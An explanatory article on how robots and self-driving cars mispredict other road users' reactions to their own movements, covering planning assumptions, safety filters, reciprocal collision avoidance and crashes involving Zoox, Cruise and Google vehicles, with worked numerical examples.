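# Robot collisions caused by wrong assumptions about how others will respond

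## What can a robot assume about the agent it is moving around?

Robots increasingly share space with people and other machines, such as self-driving cars in traffic, robot arms on factory lines and delivery carts on pavements. To avoid hitting anyone, a robot has to estimate where the others will be a few seconds from now before it commits to a movement. But the others also react to what the robot does. A driver may brake for a car that edges into the lane, or speed up to keep it out. A person reaching across a table may switch to a different mug when a robot arm goes for the nearest one. Engineers have built robots on several assumptions about these reactions, and a wrong assumption can cause a collision or leave the robot unable to proceed.

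Here, *partner* means the other agent whose path may cross the robot's, such as a pedestrian, a human driver or another robot. The partner need not be cooperative. *Influence* is the effect of the robot's physical movement on what the partner does next.

### The loop

The software of a self-driving car usually runs as a sequence of stages, which *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) surveys one by one. Localization and perception establish where the robot is and what surrounds it. A prediction module uses the last few seconds of observations to produce a probability distribution over how the surrounding agents will move in the next few seconds. A planner uses that forecast to choose a path for the robot, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. After the robot moves a little, the sequence repeats.

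The other agent watches the robot, guesses what it is about to do, and moves accordingly, so each responds to the other's movements. The usual software design uses a forecast of the agent's movement to plan the robot's path, but doesn't account for how that plan could change the forecast. *INTERACT* (2026) still describes perception, then prediction, then planning as the predominant order in modular driving software, and *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports that most existing systems fit the car's path to a forecast of everyone else.

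Running the chain again corrects some of the error, because the next forecast will include any braking or acceleration the partner has begun. But this correction comes after the partner has reacted, and by then the robot may be in the partner's path.

Let x be the joint state, meaning the positions and speeds of both agents, and let u_R and u_H be the actions of the robot and its partner (H for human, though the partner may be a machine). The next joint state depends on x, u_R and u_H. A *collision* is a joint state in which the two bodies touch or, in practice, come closer than some margin.

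*Safety* means that the bad event, here a collision, never happens, and *liveness* means that the good event, finishing the task, eventually does. Both terms come from the theory of computer programs. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter* that a robot can avoid collisions in a static room by never moving, but such a robot can't finish a task that requires movement. Researchers measure both properties as rates in experiments. In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) simulated a robot arm and a human arm reaching for objects on one table. They measured safety by the share of trials with a collision and liveness by the share in which the robot reached an object within 15 seconds.

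A robot can also become unsafe well before contact, as when a drone flies at a wall too fast to turn away. The *unsafe set* contains all states from which the robot cannot guarantee avoiding a collision. A *safety filter* is software that checks the planner's proposed actions and overrides them when a collision could otherwise become unavoidable. Physics determines which states are in the unsafe set when the obstacle is a wall, but when it is a partner, the set depends on what the designer assumes the partner might do.

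### Four assumptions

Robots most commonly use a forecast written P(u_H | x), which gives the probability of each partner action given the current state and, usually, the recent past. The forecast can be as simple as a straight line or as rich as a distribution over many possible paths. As a simple example, *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on a planner that predicts every surrounding road user will keep its current velocity. A forecast is *fixed* if it stays the same whichever plan the robot is considering. A robot that relies on a fixed forecast makes the *fixed-partner assumption* that the partner will follow its forecast path whatever the robot does. Safety filters can also rely on fixed forecasts. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026), for example, derives a high-probability guarantee from a distribution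 over human actions that depends only on past states.

Statisticians would call P(u_H | x) a *marginal prediction*, because it averages over everything the robot might do:

P(u_H | x) = Σ P(u_H | x, u_R) · P(u_R | x), summed over the robot's possible plans u_R.

Suppose that partners brake 90% of the time when a robot enters a crossing and never when it waits, and that robots entered in half of the recorded scenes. The marginal prediction, which ignores the robot's action, is a 45% chance of braking, which is wrong whether the robot enters or waits.

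Under the *worst-case assumption*, the designer drops the probabilities. The partner may take any action in a set U_H, usually every physically possible action, and the robot must have a safe response to each. *SHARP* (2021) gives the standard construction, which combines a region of states that the robot can always stay inside, even against the most harmful human action, with a filter that overrides the planner only when its next action might take the robot out of that region. Finding the region amounts to solving a game against an adversary. As with a fixed forecast, the robot's plan has no effect on what the partner might do, so controllers of both kinds are *influence-unaware*.

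An *influence-aware* controller uses a *conditional prediction*, P(u_H | x, u_R). For each candidate plan, the robot computes how the partner would probably respond and scores the plan and response together. Pandya and colleagues trained a small neural network to make this prediction for their two arms, using the last second of movement and the next two seconds of the robot's plan as input. In their simulation, the human avoids taking the same type of object as the robot. The network learned this, so its forecasts differed visibly between robot plans. A model learned from recordings may still get the size of the influence wrong.

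Joint planning goes a step further, and the robot in effect chooses the partner's actions as well as its own. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) the planner searches over u_R and u_H together for the pair that maximises one shared reward,

R_J = α R_R + (1 − α) R_H,

where R_R and R_H are the rewards of the robot and the human, and α sets how much the robot's own reward counts. Nobody controls the human's car, as the paper acknowledges, so the chosen u_H serves only as a prediction. The formula has an awkward consequence at α = 1, where the human's reward drops out: the "prediction" becomes whichever human action suits the robot best.

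Conditional prediction and joint planning both make the partner's behaviour depend on the robot's, but they differ in how they handle a partner who does not yield. A conditional prediction can keep some probability on that case, and a careful planner will allow for it. Joint planning selects one convenient action for the partner and leaves out the possibility that the partner will not yield. A robot that uses a conditional prediction but acts only on the most likely response makes much the same mistake.

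### A crossing that takes three seconds

An invented example puts numbers on this. The robot needs 3 s to enter a crossing and clear it, and it cannot turn back once it has entered. A partner approaches on the other road at 10 m/s. With constant acceleration a, the partner covers

10 × 3 + ½ × a × 3² = 30 + 4.5a metres

in those 3 s. The robot gets across if the partner starts from farther away than that.

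| Assumption about the partner | Distance covered in 3 s | Partner 40 m away | Partner 25 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed forecast: keeps 10 m/s | 30 m | go | wait |
| Worst case: accelerates at 4 m/s² | 48 m | wait | wait |
| Response to the robot: brakes at 2 m/s² | 21 m | go | go |
| Joint planning: brakes at 4 m/s² because the plan requires it | 12.5 m (stops after 2.5 s) | go | go |

When the partner is 40 m from the crossing, a robot using the fixed forecast goes, expecting 10 m to spare. If the partner accelerates at 4 m/s² instead of keeping its speed, it reaches the crossing after 2.6 s, while the robot is still there. A robot that guards against this worst case waits, but the wait is unnecessary if the partner keeps its speed.

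When the partner is 25 m from the crossing point, a robot using the fixed forecast predicts that the partner will cover 30 m in the 3 s the robot needs to clear, so it waits and avoids a collision. A robot that assumes the partner will brake at 2 m/s² predicts that the partner will still be moving but 4 m short of the crossing point after 3 s, so it goes. If the partner is *stubborn*, meaning that it does not change course in response to the robot, it covers the 25 m in 2.5 s and hits the robot half a second before the robot would have cleared. A partner that brakes can also hit the robot. If it brakes at 1 m/s², it covers 25.5 m in the 3 s and causes a collision. Braking at the full 2 m/s² also fails to prevent one if the partner starts more than about three quarters of a second late.

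Waiting is not always the better choice in steady traffic, even though a mistaken "go" causes a collision and a mistaken "wait" loses time. The worst-case robot needs a gap of 48 m, which at 10 m/s means cars at least 4.8 s apart. If cars come every 4 s, it never crosses, while the robot with the fixed forecast needs only 3 s and can take any gap. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

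### What a safety guarantee covers

Every safety guarantee in this field has an "as long as" in it. The set of partner actions against which a controller protects is its *control bound*, and the guarantee holds only while the partner's real action lies inside that bound:

u_H(t) ∈ U_H at every time t.

The coverage condition requires the assumed bound to include whatever the partner actually does. In the crossing example, a filter built for accelerations up to 4 m/s² does not guarantee safety around a partner who reaches 6 m/s². The worst-case assumption tries to meet the condition by making the bound as large as physics allows. The alternative is to use a forecast to set a smaller bound, and to accept that the forecast may be wrong.

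*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) shows this narrowing in a simulation where a car meets someone crossing the road, either on foot or on a Segway (a self-balancing scooter). The car keeps a *belief*, a probability for each type of partner, and updates it as the person moves. The bound allows a pedestrian speeds of up to 2 m/s in either direction along one axis, and a rider up to 8 m/s in one direction. When the probability of a type falls below 0.2, the filter stops guarding against that type. Once the car is more than 80% sure that the person is on foot, the filter therefore no longer protects against a rider moving at 5 m/s.

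Hu then measured how often a lapse leads to failure, meaning a collision or a car off the road, in 20,000 simulated trials against an opponent trained to defeat the car. The opponent's action fell outside the inferred bound in 475 trials, and 338 of those (71%) ended in failure. The other 19,525 trials had 100 failures (about 0.5%), presumably because the filter is a neural network that only approximates the exact solution. About three quarters of all failures therefore came from a fortieth of the trials. The difference between the two rates is too large to dismiss, though neither is a good estimate for ordinary pedestrians, because the opponent was unusually hostile.

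If the bound on the other agent's actions is too wide, the robot may become overly conservative. *Safety with Agency* (2025) notes this problem in early work on human-robot interaction, where filters guarded against worst-case human decisions. In a separate run of 1,000 trials, Hu compared the belief-based filter with one that assumed the opponent could take any of its available actions throughout. The car finished its task in 99.8% of trials with the belief-based filter and 37.6% with the other. The more cautious filter was also less safe, with a safe rate of 77.7% against 94.3%. An exactly computed worst-case filter should be at least as safe from any state where safety is possible. But both of these filters were learned approximations, and widening the bound in a learned filter does not reliably make it safer.

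Pandya and colleagues measured how much the different assumptions shrink the bound. Each of the human arm's two control inputs had a feasible range of 20 units, and a worst-case filter must cover all of it. A marginal prediction cut the ranges to 12.3 and 12.7 units on average, and a conditional prediction, which takes the robot's plan into account, cut them to 7.8 and 8.3. The conditional prediction lost most of that advantage when the human was changing its goal in response to the robot's plan. At those moments, the ranges were 13.8 and 13.6 units for the marginal prediction and 12.7 and 12.9 for the conditional one.

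Hu's statistical certificate for the belief-based filter also assumes that the two agents' actions, including the filter's interventions, do not change the distribution of interactions from which the test trials came. Hu grants that this assumption may fail when the filtered robot substantially influences the other agent. Engineers can therefore remove the fixed-partner assumption from a controller and still rely on a version of it when they certify that controller.

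### Two kinds of overconfidence

The two robots that drove into the crossing and got hit were both overconfident, but about nearly opposite things. The robot at 40 m went because it was sure that the partner would not change its speed, and the robot at 25 m went because it was sure that the partner would give way. "Influence-unaware" describes only the robot at 40 m. The robot at 25 m already had a model of its own influence and relied on it too heavily, so putting more emphasis on the fact that robots affect people would not have helped.

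An influence-unaware controller is not necessarily overconfident, either. The worst-case filter has no model of influence, yet it waited at both distances. Even a fixed forecast often errs towards caution, because a robot that expects nobody to make room expects fewer gaps than there will be. In dense crowds this causes the "freezing robot" problem, in which the robot finds no clear path and stops. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) relays the argument that even perfect forecasts of each pedestrian would not fix this if the robot anticipates no cooperation.

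For this reason, some papers use the opposite word. Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021), in *Contingencies from Observations*, call a planner "underconfident" when it ignores the robot's effect on the human, and "overconfident" when it plans the actions of both. They tested one of each in a driving simulator, on left turns, right turns and overtaking, with another car that only sometimes yielded. The underconfident planner reached its goal in all 90 episodes, but never as quickly as an expert driver would have. In the left turns, it always waited for the oncoming car to pass. The overconfident planner reached its goal in 82 of 90 episodes, and in 30 it was as quick as the expert and had no near-collision. It had a near-collision every time the other car did not yield.

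In that experiment, ignoring influence delayed the robot, and counting on it made the robot less safe. But the underconfident planner had an advantage in the comparison. Rhinehart and colleagues gave it the equivalent of a perfect model of the paths open to each car, so it could not act on a wrong forecast, as the robot at 40 m did.

A safety filter can also rely on others giving way. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) protects against a bounded set of human behaviours and assumes that people will take some evasive action, such as braking, when safety requires it. In one of its examples, the robot crosses an intersection ahead of a human because a responsible human would brake slightly. If the human is looking at a phone, the filter is in the same position as the robot at 25 m.

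## How can a robot hit a partner who changes course because of it?

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi hit a passenger car in Las Vegas. The car had been approaching the robotaxi's lane from the side. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car would continue into the lane, so it slowed the robotaxi and steered right. The car stopped instead. The robotaxi braked hard, but too late to avoid hitting it. *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025) reproduces the company's statement, which describes the car as "fully yielding" and staying in the shoulder lane. Nobody was hurt, and both vehicles had minor damage.

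Steering right would presumably have taken the robotaxi behind the car if the car had kept moving across the lane. But the car was standing at the roadside, so steering right took the robotaxi towards it.

Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Zoox gave the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction". The fault appears when another vehicle edges out of a driveway at right angles to the road and then stops, but only if the Zoox vehicle is travelling faster than 40 mph. Zoox identified the 40 mph threshold through simulation and analysis two days after the crash, and by 17 April it had updated all its vehicles on public roads.

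The robotaxi was overconfident that the other driver would pull out in front of it and not change course. Google's car, by contrast, was counting on another driver's courtesy when it hit a bus in 2016. A worst-case assumption would have required the robotaxi to prepare for the other car to stop as well as pull out, so its confident forecast of bad driving was less cautious than it sounds.

The driver probably stopped because of the robotaxi, though nobody has shown this. Drivers leaving a driveway normally stop for traffic, and the word "yielding" implies that this driver did too. But that is Zoox's interpretation, and the company's two accounts differ. Zoox said publicly that the car was "quickly approaching" the lane, while its recall report is about vehicles that creep forward. A driver who creeps to the edge of the road may intend to stop there whatever is coming.

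Zoox also did not disclose whether its predictor took the robotaxi's plan into account. If it made a marginal prediction, the robotaxi's plan had no effect on the forecast. But a conditional prediction could have failed in the same way, by underestimating the chance that the driver would stop for a robotaxi at that distance and speed.

### Why speed matters

Replanning helps only if the robot notices in time that the other car has stopped, and that depends heavily on speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot takes 0.5 s to react to the stopped car and can then brake at 7 m/s². From a speed of v it needs

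0.5v + v² / (2 × 7) metres

to come to a halt. At 18 m/s, just over 40 mph, that is 9 m of delay and 23 m of braking, or 32 m in all. If the car is 25 m ahead, the robot has 16 m left when its brakes come on, and it hits the car at √(18² − 2 × 7 × 16) = 10 m/s. At 11 m/s (25 mph) the robot needs only 14 m and stops with 11 m to spare. The highest speed from which it can stop within 25 m is about 15.5 m/s, or 35 mph.

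Zoox did not publish the distances and delays behind its 40 mph threshold, so the calculation explains why a threshold exists but not why it is 40 mph. It also suggests why the company objected to the prediction's confidence as well as its inaccuracy. A planner can slow down early or keep a path open if its forecast gives the car some real probability of stopping. A forecast that the car will almost certainly move gives the planner no reason to do either until new evidence changes the forecast, and at 18 m/s every extra tenth of a second uses up 1.8 m of road.

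### The partner who brakes politely

The cause of the partner's stop in Las Vegas is uncertain, but in an invented example we can specify the cause. Suppose a partner is 20 m from a crossing point and moving at 10 m/s, so a fixed forecast puts it at the crossing point at 2.0 s. The robot plans to pass behind it and occupy the crossing point from 2.5 s to 3.5 s. If the partner keeps its speed, they miss each other by half a second.

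The partner's driver sees the robot coming but can't tell that it means to pass behind. To let the robot through, the driver brakes gently at 2 m/s². The partner now reaches the crossing at the time t for which

10t − ½ × 2 × t² = 20,

which gives t = 5 − √5 = 2.76 s. By then the robot has been in the crossing for a quarter of a second, and the partner hits it at 4.5 m/s. The forecast was correct for a partner who ignored the robot. The robot's approach made it wrong.

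How hard the partner brakes matters a great deal, and not in a simple direction. Treating the partner as a point to keep the arithmetic short:

| Partner's braking | Reaches the crossing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 s | passes ahead of the robot |
| 1 m/s² | 2.25 s | passes ahead of the robot |
| 2 m/s² | 2.76 s | collision |
| 2.4 m/s² | 3.33 s | collision |
| 3 m/s² | never, stops 3.3 m short | robot passes safely |

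If the partner brakes at between 1.6 and about 2.45 m/s², they enter the crossing while the robot is there. A driver who braked harder, or hardly at all, would have been safe.

Suppose the robot keeps updating its forecast, each time measuring the partner's current speed and assuming it will stay constant. As the partner slows, the partner's forecast arrival time moves from 2.0 s to 2.19 s after half a second of braking and 2.38 s after a full second. It reaches 2.5 s, the first sign of a conflict, only after 1.38 s of braking. If the robot is travelling at 11 m/s, it is then 12.3 m from the crossing but needs 14 m to stop, given the delay and brakes assumed earlier. It enters the crossing at 2.73 s and stops almost 2 m inside, in the path of the partner, who arrives at 2.76 s.

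Even without a model of influence, the robot would have predicted the conflict as soon as it could measure the partner's braking, if it had extrapolated that braking as well as the partner's speed. An influence-aware controller could have predicted the conflict before the driver touched the pedal, but only if it had estimated roughly how hard the driver would brake. A model that predicted braking at 3 m/s² would have wrongly predicted that the partner would stop short, and the robot would have driven into the same collision. A safety filter that takes its control bound from a marginal forecast is also vulnerable if the bound excludes the gentle braking that the robot's approach causes.

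### Two robots that expect each other to hold course

When two robots run the same software, each can assume the other will hold its course, and both are wrong as soon as either moves aside. The standard illustration uses the *velocity obstacle*, which Fiorini and Shiller introduced in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles* as a quick way to choose a safe velocity among moving objects.

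Take a robot A and an obstacle B, both discs, with velocities v_A and v_B. Only their relative velocity, v_A − v_B, decides whether they will touch. Shrink A to a point and enlarge B by A's radius, which leaves the problem unchanged. A collision is coming if a line from A in the direction of the relative velocity runs into the enlarged disc. All the relative velocities that do so form a cone with its tip at A. Adding v_B to each of them gives the velocity obstacle:

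VO(v_B) = all velocities v_A at which A will hit B, if B keeps the velocity v_B.

The robot picks a reachable velocity outside this set. If there are several obstacles, it picks one outside every obstacle's set. Because real obstacles change speed, Fiorini and Shiller had the robot recompute the set at regular intervals. They tried the method on a simulated car crossing motorway traffic from the fast lane to an exit ramp.

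*Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, 2008) describes what happens when B is also avoiding A. Suppose A and B are on a collision course. A swerves to a new velocity v′_A, which is safe if B keeps its velocity v_B. Since only the relative velocity matters, v_B is also safe against v′_A. But B has swerved too, so by the same argument A's old velocity is now safe against B's new one. If the old velocities led straight to their goals, both robots return to them. They are then on a collision course again, slightly closer together, and the cycle repeats.

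Two robots can oscillate like this and still get past each other, but each mistaken return to the old course leaves them less distance in which to resolve the conflict. In a simulation of twelve agents crossing a circle to the opposite side, van den Berg and colleagues describe the oscillating paths as chaotic.

### Half the avoidance each

The remedy that van den Berg and colleagues proposed is for each robot to make half of the correction. Instead of jumping to a velocity outside the velocity obstacle, A takes the average of that velocity and its present one. The velocities it must avoid form the *reciprocal velocity obstacle*:

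RVO = all velocities v′_A for which 2v′_A − v_A lies in VO(v_B).

This is the original cone with its tip moved from v_B to (v_A + v_B)/2. The shift removes the oscillation. If A changes its velocity by u and B by −u, the sum v_A + v_B stays the same, so the cone does not move. A's old velocity is still inside the cone, so A does not return to it.

To prove the rule is safe, suppose both robots follow it and choose to pass on the right. Then the relative velocity 2v′_A − v_A − v_B lies to the right of the cone for a stationary B, and so does v_A + v_B − 2v′_B. The velocities to the right of the cone form a half-plane, so the average of these two is also in it. That average is v′_A − v′_B, the new relative velocity, so the robots miss each other. The proof depends on both robots making their half of the correction and choosing the same side.

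Two discs of radius 0.5 m show how much the conditions matter. They approach head-on at 1 m/s each, starting with their centres 10 m apart, so the centres would meet in 5 s. The discs can pass without colliding only if their centres are about 1 m apart sideways by then.

| A's sidestep | B's sidestep | Sideways distance between centres | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m in the opposite direction | 1.0 m | just clear |
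| 0.5 m | none | 0.5 m | collision |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m in the same direction | 0 m | head-on collision |
| 1.0 m | none | 1.0 m | just clear |

If B does not change course, A's half of the correction is not enough to avoid a collision. A robot using the ordinary velocity obstacle would have moved the full metre and been safe, because that method assumes the partner will hold its course. The reciprocal rule thus replaces one overconfident assumption about B with another, that B will do half the avoiding.

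In practice A recomputes its velocity at every time step. If B keeps its velocity, each step moves A half of the remaining way to a safe velocity, so A has made 50% of the needed correction after one step, 75% after two and 88% after three. With the 0.25 s steps that van den Berg and colleagues used, 5 s is plenty of time to recover. A robot that first sees its partner half a second before contact gets only two steps, and the missing quarter of the correction may cause the collision.

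The paper also generalises the rule to unequal shares, with A taking a fraction α of the correction and B taking 1 − α, which suits traffic where one side has priority. But the fractions must add up to at least one, and the robots do not communicate. If each thinks it has priority and takes 30%, the discs in the example end up with 0.6 m between centres and collide.

It is also hard for robots to agree on which side to pass each other. Van den Berg and colleagues proved that two robots will choose the same side if each picks the safe velocity closest to its current one. But Snape, van den Berg and colleagues, in *Independent Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots with Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles*, point out that to reach its destination, each robot must in practice pick the velocity closest to the one it would prefer. The guarantee then no longer holds, and it never covered more than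 two robots. The result is what they call a "reciprocal dance", like two people in a corridor who step the same way when trying to pass each other.

Under their fix, the robot uses its current velocity to work out which side both robots should pass on. If it passes on that side, it makes half the correction, as before. If it tries the other side, perhaps because a third robot is in the way, it can no longer assume any help and must make the whole correction itself. Snape and colleagues ran the method on small wheeled robots derived from a vacuum cleaner, tracked by an overhead camera, and reported collision-free movement even when they added sensor error and delay. All the robots ran the same program, so the experiment did not include a partner that fails to make its half of the correction.

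Crowding weakens the guarantee further. When every reachable velocity lies inside some reciprocal velocity obstacle, van den Berg and colleagues let the robot choose one anyway. It picks the velocity with the lowest penalty, which combines the distance from the robot's preferred velocity with a weight divided by the expected time to collision. It calculates that time by assuming that the others will cooperate.

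### Collisions among reacting robots

*Learning Interaction-Aware Trajectory Predictions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Zhu, Martinez Claramunt and colleagues, 2021) measured how often forecasts that ignore reactions end in a collision. Six simulated quadrotors (small four-rotor drones) had to change places without communicating. Each drone planned one second ahead, twenty times a second, and steered clear of where it expected the others to be. In one version, it expected them to keep their current velocity. In another, it predicted their movements with a neural network trained on recordings of drones that had avoided each other while sharing their plans. The table shows how many of the 50 runs of each task had a collision.

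| Task | Constant-velocity forecast | Learned forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Swap across a regular hexagon | 4 | 0 |
| Swap across an irregular hexagon | 15 | 3 |
| Swap in pairs | 3 | 0 |
| Fly between random points | 0 | 0 |

A difference of 4 to 0 in 50 runs could be luck, but a difference of 15 to 3 is very unlikely to be. The partners here certainly reacted, because their planners made them, so this is firmer evidence than any road crash that a robot can collide with a partner it influences if it relies on a fixed forecast. It still doesn't completely isolate the effect of influence, because a constant-velocity forecast also misses turns that a drone makes to give a third drone room or to reach its goal.

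The learned forecast used only past movements, so the drones relying on it were still influence-unaware. It did better because it was trained on recordings of drones that give way to each other, so its predictions included the usual amount of giving way. That worked as long as the partners behaved like the drones in the recordings.

Zhu and colleagues tested this condition by replacing some of the six drones with ones that each kept to their own cell of airspace, the region nearer to that drone than to any other, with a buffer at the edge. A team of only cell-keeping drones never collided in any of the four tasks, though it took about twice as long as the learned planner for the hexagon swaps. In the regular hexagon, a team using only the learned forecast also had no collisions, but mixed teams collided in 2 of 50 runs with two cell-keeping drones, 4 with three and 1 with four. The numbers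 are small, but Zhu and colleagues attribute the collisions to wrong forecasts of the unfamiliar drones.

### Stopping in someone's path

Whether braking is safe depends on what other road users do next, though most road vehicles treat it as the safe response when a forecast goes wrong. A crash on 3 June 2022 shows this. A driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that this car would turn right, into the road the Cruise car was entering, and braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The oncoming car then left the right-turn lane, went straight on and hit the right rear of the stationary Cruise car.

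Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) covers 80 vehicles and describes this as the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. With only one event, the true rate is very uncertain and could be anywhere from about one in 22,000 turns to one in five million. The police put most of the fault on the speeding driver, but Cruise stopped making left turns across traffic until it had updated its software. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) explains that the company was filing a recall at NHTSA's suggestion, to make the facts public.

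The other driver changed path after the Cruise car braked, perhaps to get around it because it had stopped in the junction. Or the driver may have meant to go straight all along and used the turning lane to pass other traffic. Cruise gave no reason for the change of path. If the driver was swerving around the robot, the robot's own braking made its prediction wrong; otherwise, the crash resulted from an ordinary error in forecasting a driver who was breaking the rules.

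Cruise determined that its updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash, but did not describe how it tested this. The test method matters for any such claim because a simulation that replays a recorded crash usually keeps the other car on its recorded path whatever the new software does. It therefore relies on the same assumption that the other car won't respond to the robot.

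Hard braking also endangers whoever is behind. Zoox filed an earlier recall, 25E-019, after two crashes in April 2024 involving converted test cars with safety drivers on board. In Las Vegas, a car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco four days later, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up fast behind a car and crossed from its left to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked. Both motorcyclists rear-ended the Zoox cars, and Claims Journal (2025) reports that both were injured. The recall covered 258 vehicles. NHTSA's *PE24015 Close Resume*, which closed the agency's investigation, lists four crashes linked to sudden braking, including these two, and three injuries.

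A robot car that brakes hard for a collision that was never going to happen can use up the following distance of a driver or rider behind it, who had no reason to expect the braking. Suppose a car and a motorcycle behind it are both travelling at 15 m/s, 10 m apart, and the rider needs 1 s to react. If the car brakes at 7 m/s² and the rider then does the same, the motorcycle hits the car 1.9 s after the car starts braking, with a speed difference of 7 m/s. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² instead and the rider again brakes at 7 m/s², the gap never falls below about 7.4 m.

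Neither crash shows a partner changing course because of the robot. The Las Vegas rider may have been overtaking because the car was slow or hesitant, but Zoox did not report what the car had been doing beforehand. The San Francisco rider was already weaving through traffic. In both cases the rider could not respond quickly enough, and a robot that brakes without considering this is relying on the partner behind it to make room. Zoox told NHTSA that in its preliminary view neither fault was a safety defect, given the low severity and the rarity of the situations, but recalled the software in light of the agency's position.

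### How common such crashes are

These incidents are few, and Waymo's vehicles, at least, crash much less often than human drivers. Through June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel. It counts 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on the same kinds of street, a reduction of 82%. The human estimate excludes freeways and adjusts for unreported crashes.

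The company's comparison has some outside support. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers in the same places.

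The improvement over human drivers varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes involving crossing paths at intersections, the situation in most of the examples so far. Human drivers would have had about 404, so the reduction is 96%. Crashes in which the front of one vehicle hits the rear of another make up almost half of Waymo's total, with 88 compared with 169 for human drivers, a reduction of only 48%. This pattern is expected if robots now handle crossing traffic well and the remaining crashes depend more on the drivers behind them. But the published counts do not separate crashes in which a Waymo braked unnecessarily from those in which someone ran into a car waiting at a red light.

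Outsiders can't calculate the same rate for other companies, which must report crashes but not miles, and IIHS could not calculate one for any of them. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (August 2026) has since quoted a Zoox vice president who put its robotaxis' total at 3 million miles and said this gave "quite a high confidence" in the company's own risk calculations. At the human rate that Waymo uses, 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, average drivers would have had fewer than one such crash in that distance. So the mileage can't yet show much about serious crashes, and the case for Zoox's safety on serious crashes still rests mainly on simulation and analysis.

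## How can a robot that counts on others to give way cause a collision?

On 14 February 2016, a self-driving Lexus that Google was testing in Mountain View, California, steered into the side of a city bus. The Lexus was about to turn right at a junction. Its lane was wide enough for two lines of traffic, so it had moved to the kerb side to pass cars waiting to go straight on. It stopped because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. After the light turned green and a few cars had passed, the Lexus began to steer left around the sandbags. The test driver saw the bus approaching in the mirror but expected it to slow down or stop. About three seconds later, the left front corner of the Lexus hit the bus. The Lexus was travelling at under 2 mph and the bus at about 15 mph, according to the accident report quoted in *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016). No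 one was injured.

The software had made the same prediction as the test driver. "We thought the bus was going to slow down," said Chris Urmson, the head of the project, in an interview that Valvur (2016), in *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus*, quotes. Google's guess about the bus driver was that he or she expected the Lexus to stay put. Four things could have happened:

| | Bus keeps going | Bus slows |
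|---|---|---|
| **Lexus waits** | bus goes first | both lose a little time |
| **Lexus pulls out** | collision | Lexus goes first |

Either vehicle could safely have gone first if both drivers had expected the same one to do so. Google's side expected the Lexus to go first, and the bus driver, if Google guessed right, expected the bus to. If either side had been a little more pessimistic about what the other would do, the crash would not have happened. The car was counting on the bus to yield, while the bus driver would have been making the fixed-partner assumption that the stationary car would stay stopped. The collision may therefore have needed both kinds of overconfidence.

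The prediction was physically plausible. At 15 mph, the bus covered about 20 m in those three seconds. Even after taking a second to react, the driver could have stopped within that distance by braking at 1.7 m/s², which is gentle enough for standing passengers. But the prediction also depended on the driver being willing to brake.

Urmson did not explain why the software predicted that the bus would slow. It may have predicted that the bus would make room for the Lexus, as the test driver did, or just that it would slow for the junction. Google's fix suggests that the software expected the bus to make room. The Los Angeles Times' *Video shows Google self-driving car hitting bus in Silicon Valley* reports that Google changed the software to reflect that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield. This improves predictions about large vehicles, but it doesn't determine what the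 car should do when a vehicle that usually yields does not.

### Planning as the leader

A planner could treat the bus table above as a game and solve it for both drivers, but *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) gives three reasons not to. The computation is intractable, and people do not seem to make everyday decisions this way. Such games also tend to have several equilibria, which are combinations of choices where neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. With several equilibria, such as the two in the bus table, the planner cannot tell which one the person has in mind.

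Joint planning avoids the problem by treating the human as a perfect collaborator who wants what the robot wants. Dragan reports that this can work well if the robot keeps replanning. In an online study, 234 people solved route-planning puzzles with a simulated robot. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the joint plan each time the person reached a target than when it stuck to its original plan. But a wrong guess about the person only slowed the team down in those puzzles, while in traffic the robot may discover its mistake too late to replan.

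Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, give the human a separate reward function, R_H. The robot plans first, and the human responds in whatever way is best for the human. If u_R and u_H now stand for the two agents' actions over the next few seconds, the robot solves one optimisation inside another:

u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

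u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

For each plan it considers, the robot works out the human's best response, then picks the plan that is best for itself given that response. Game theorists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. The robot carries out the first step of its plan, observes the result and plans again.

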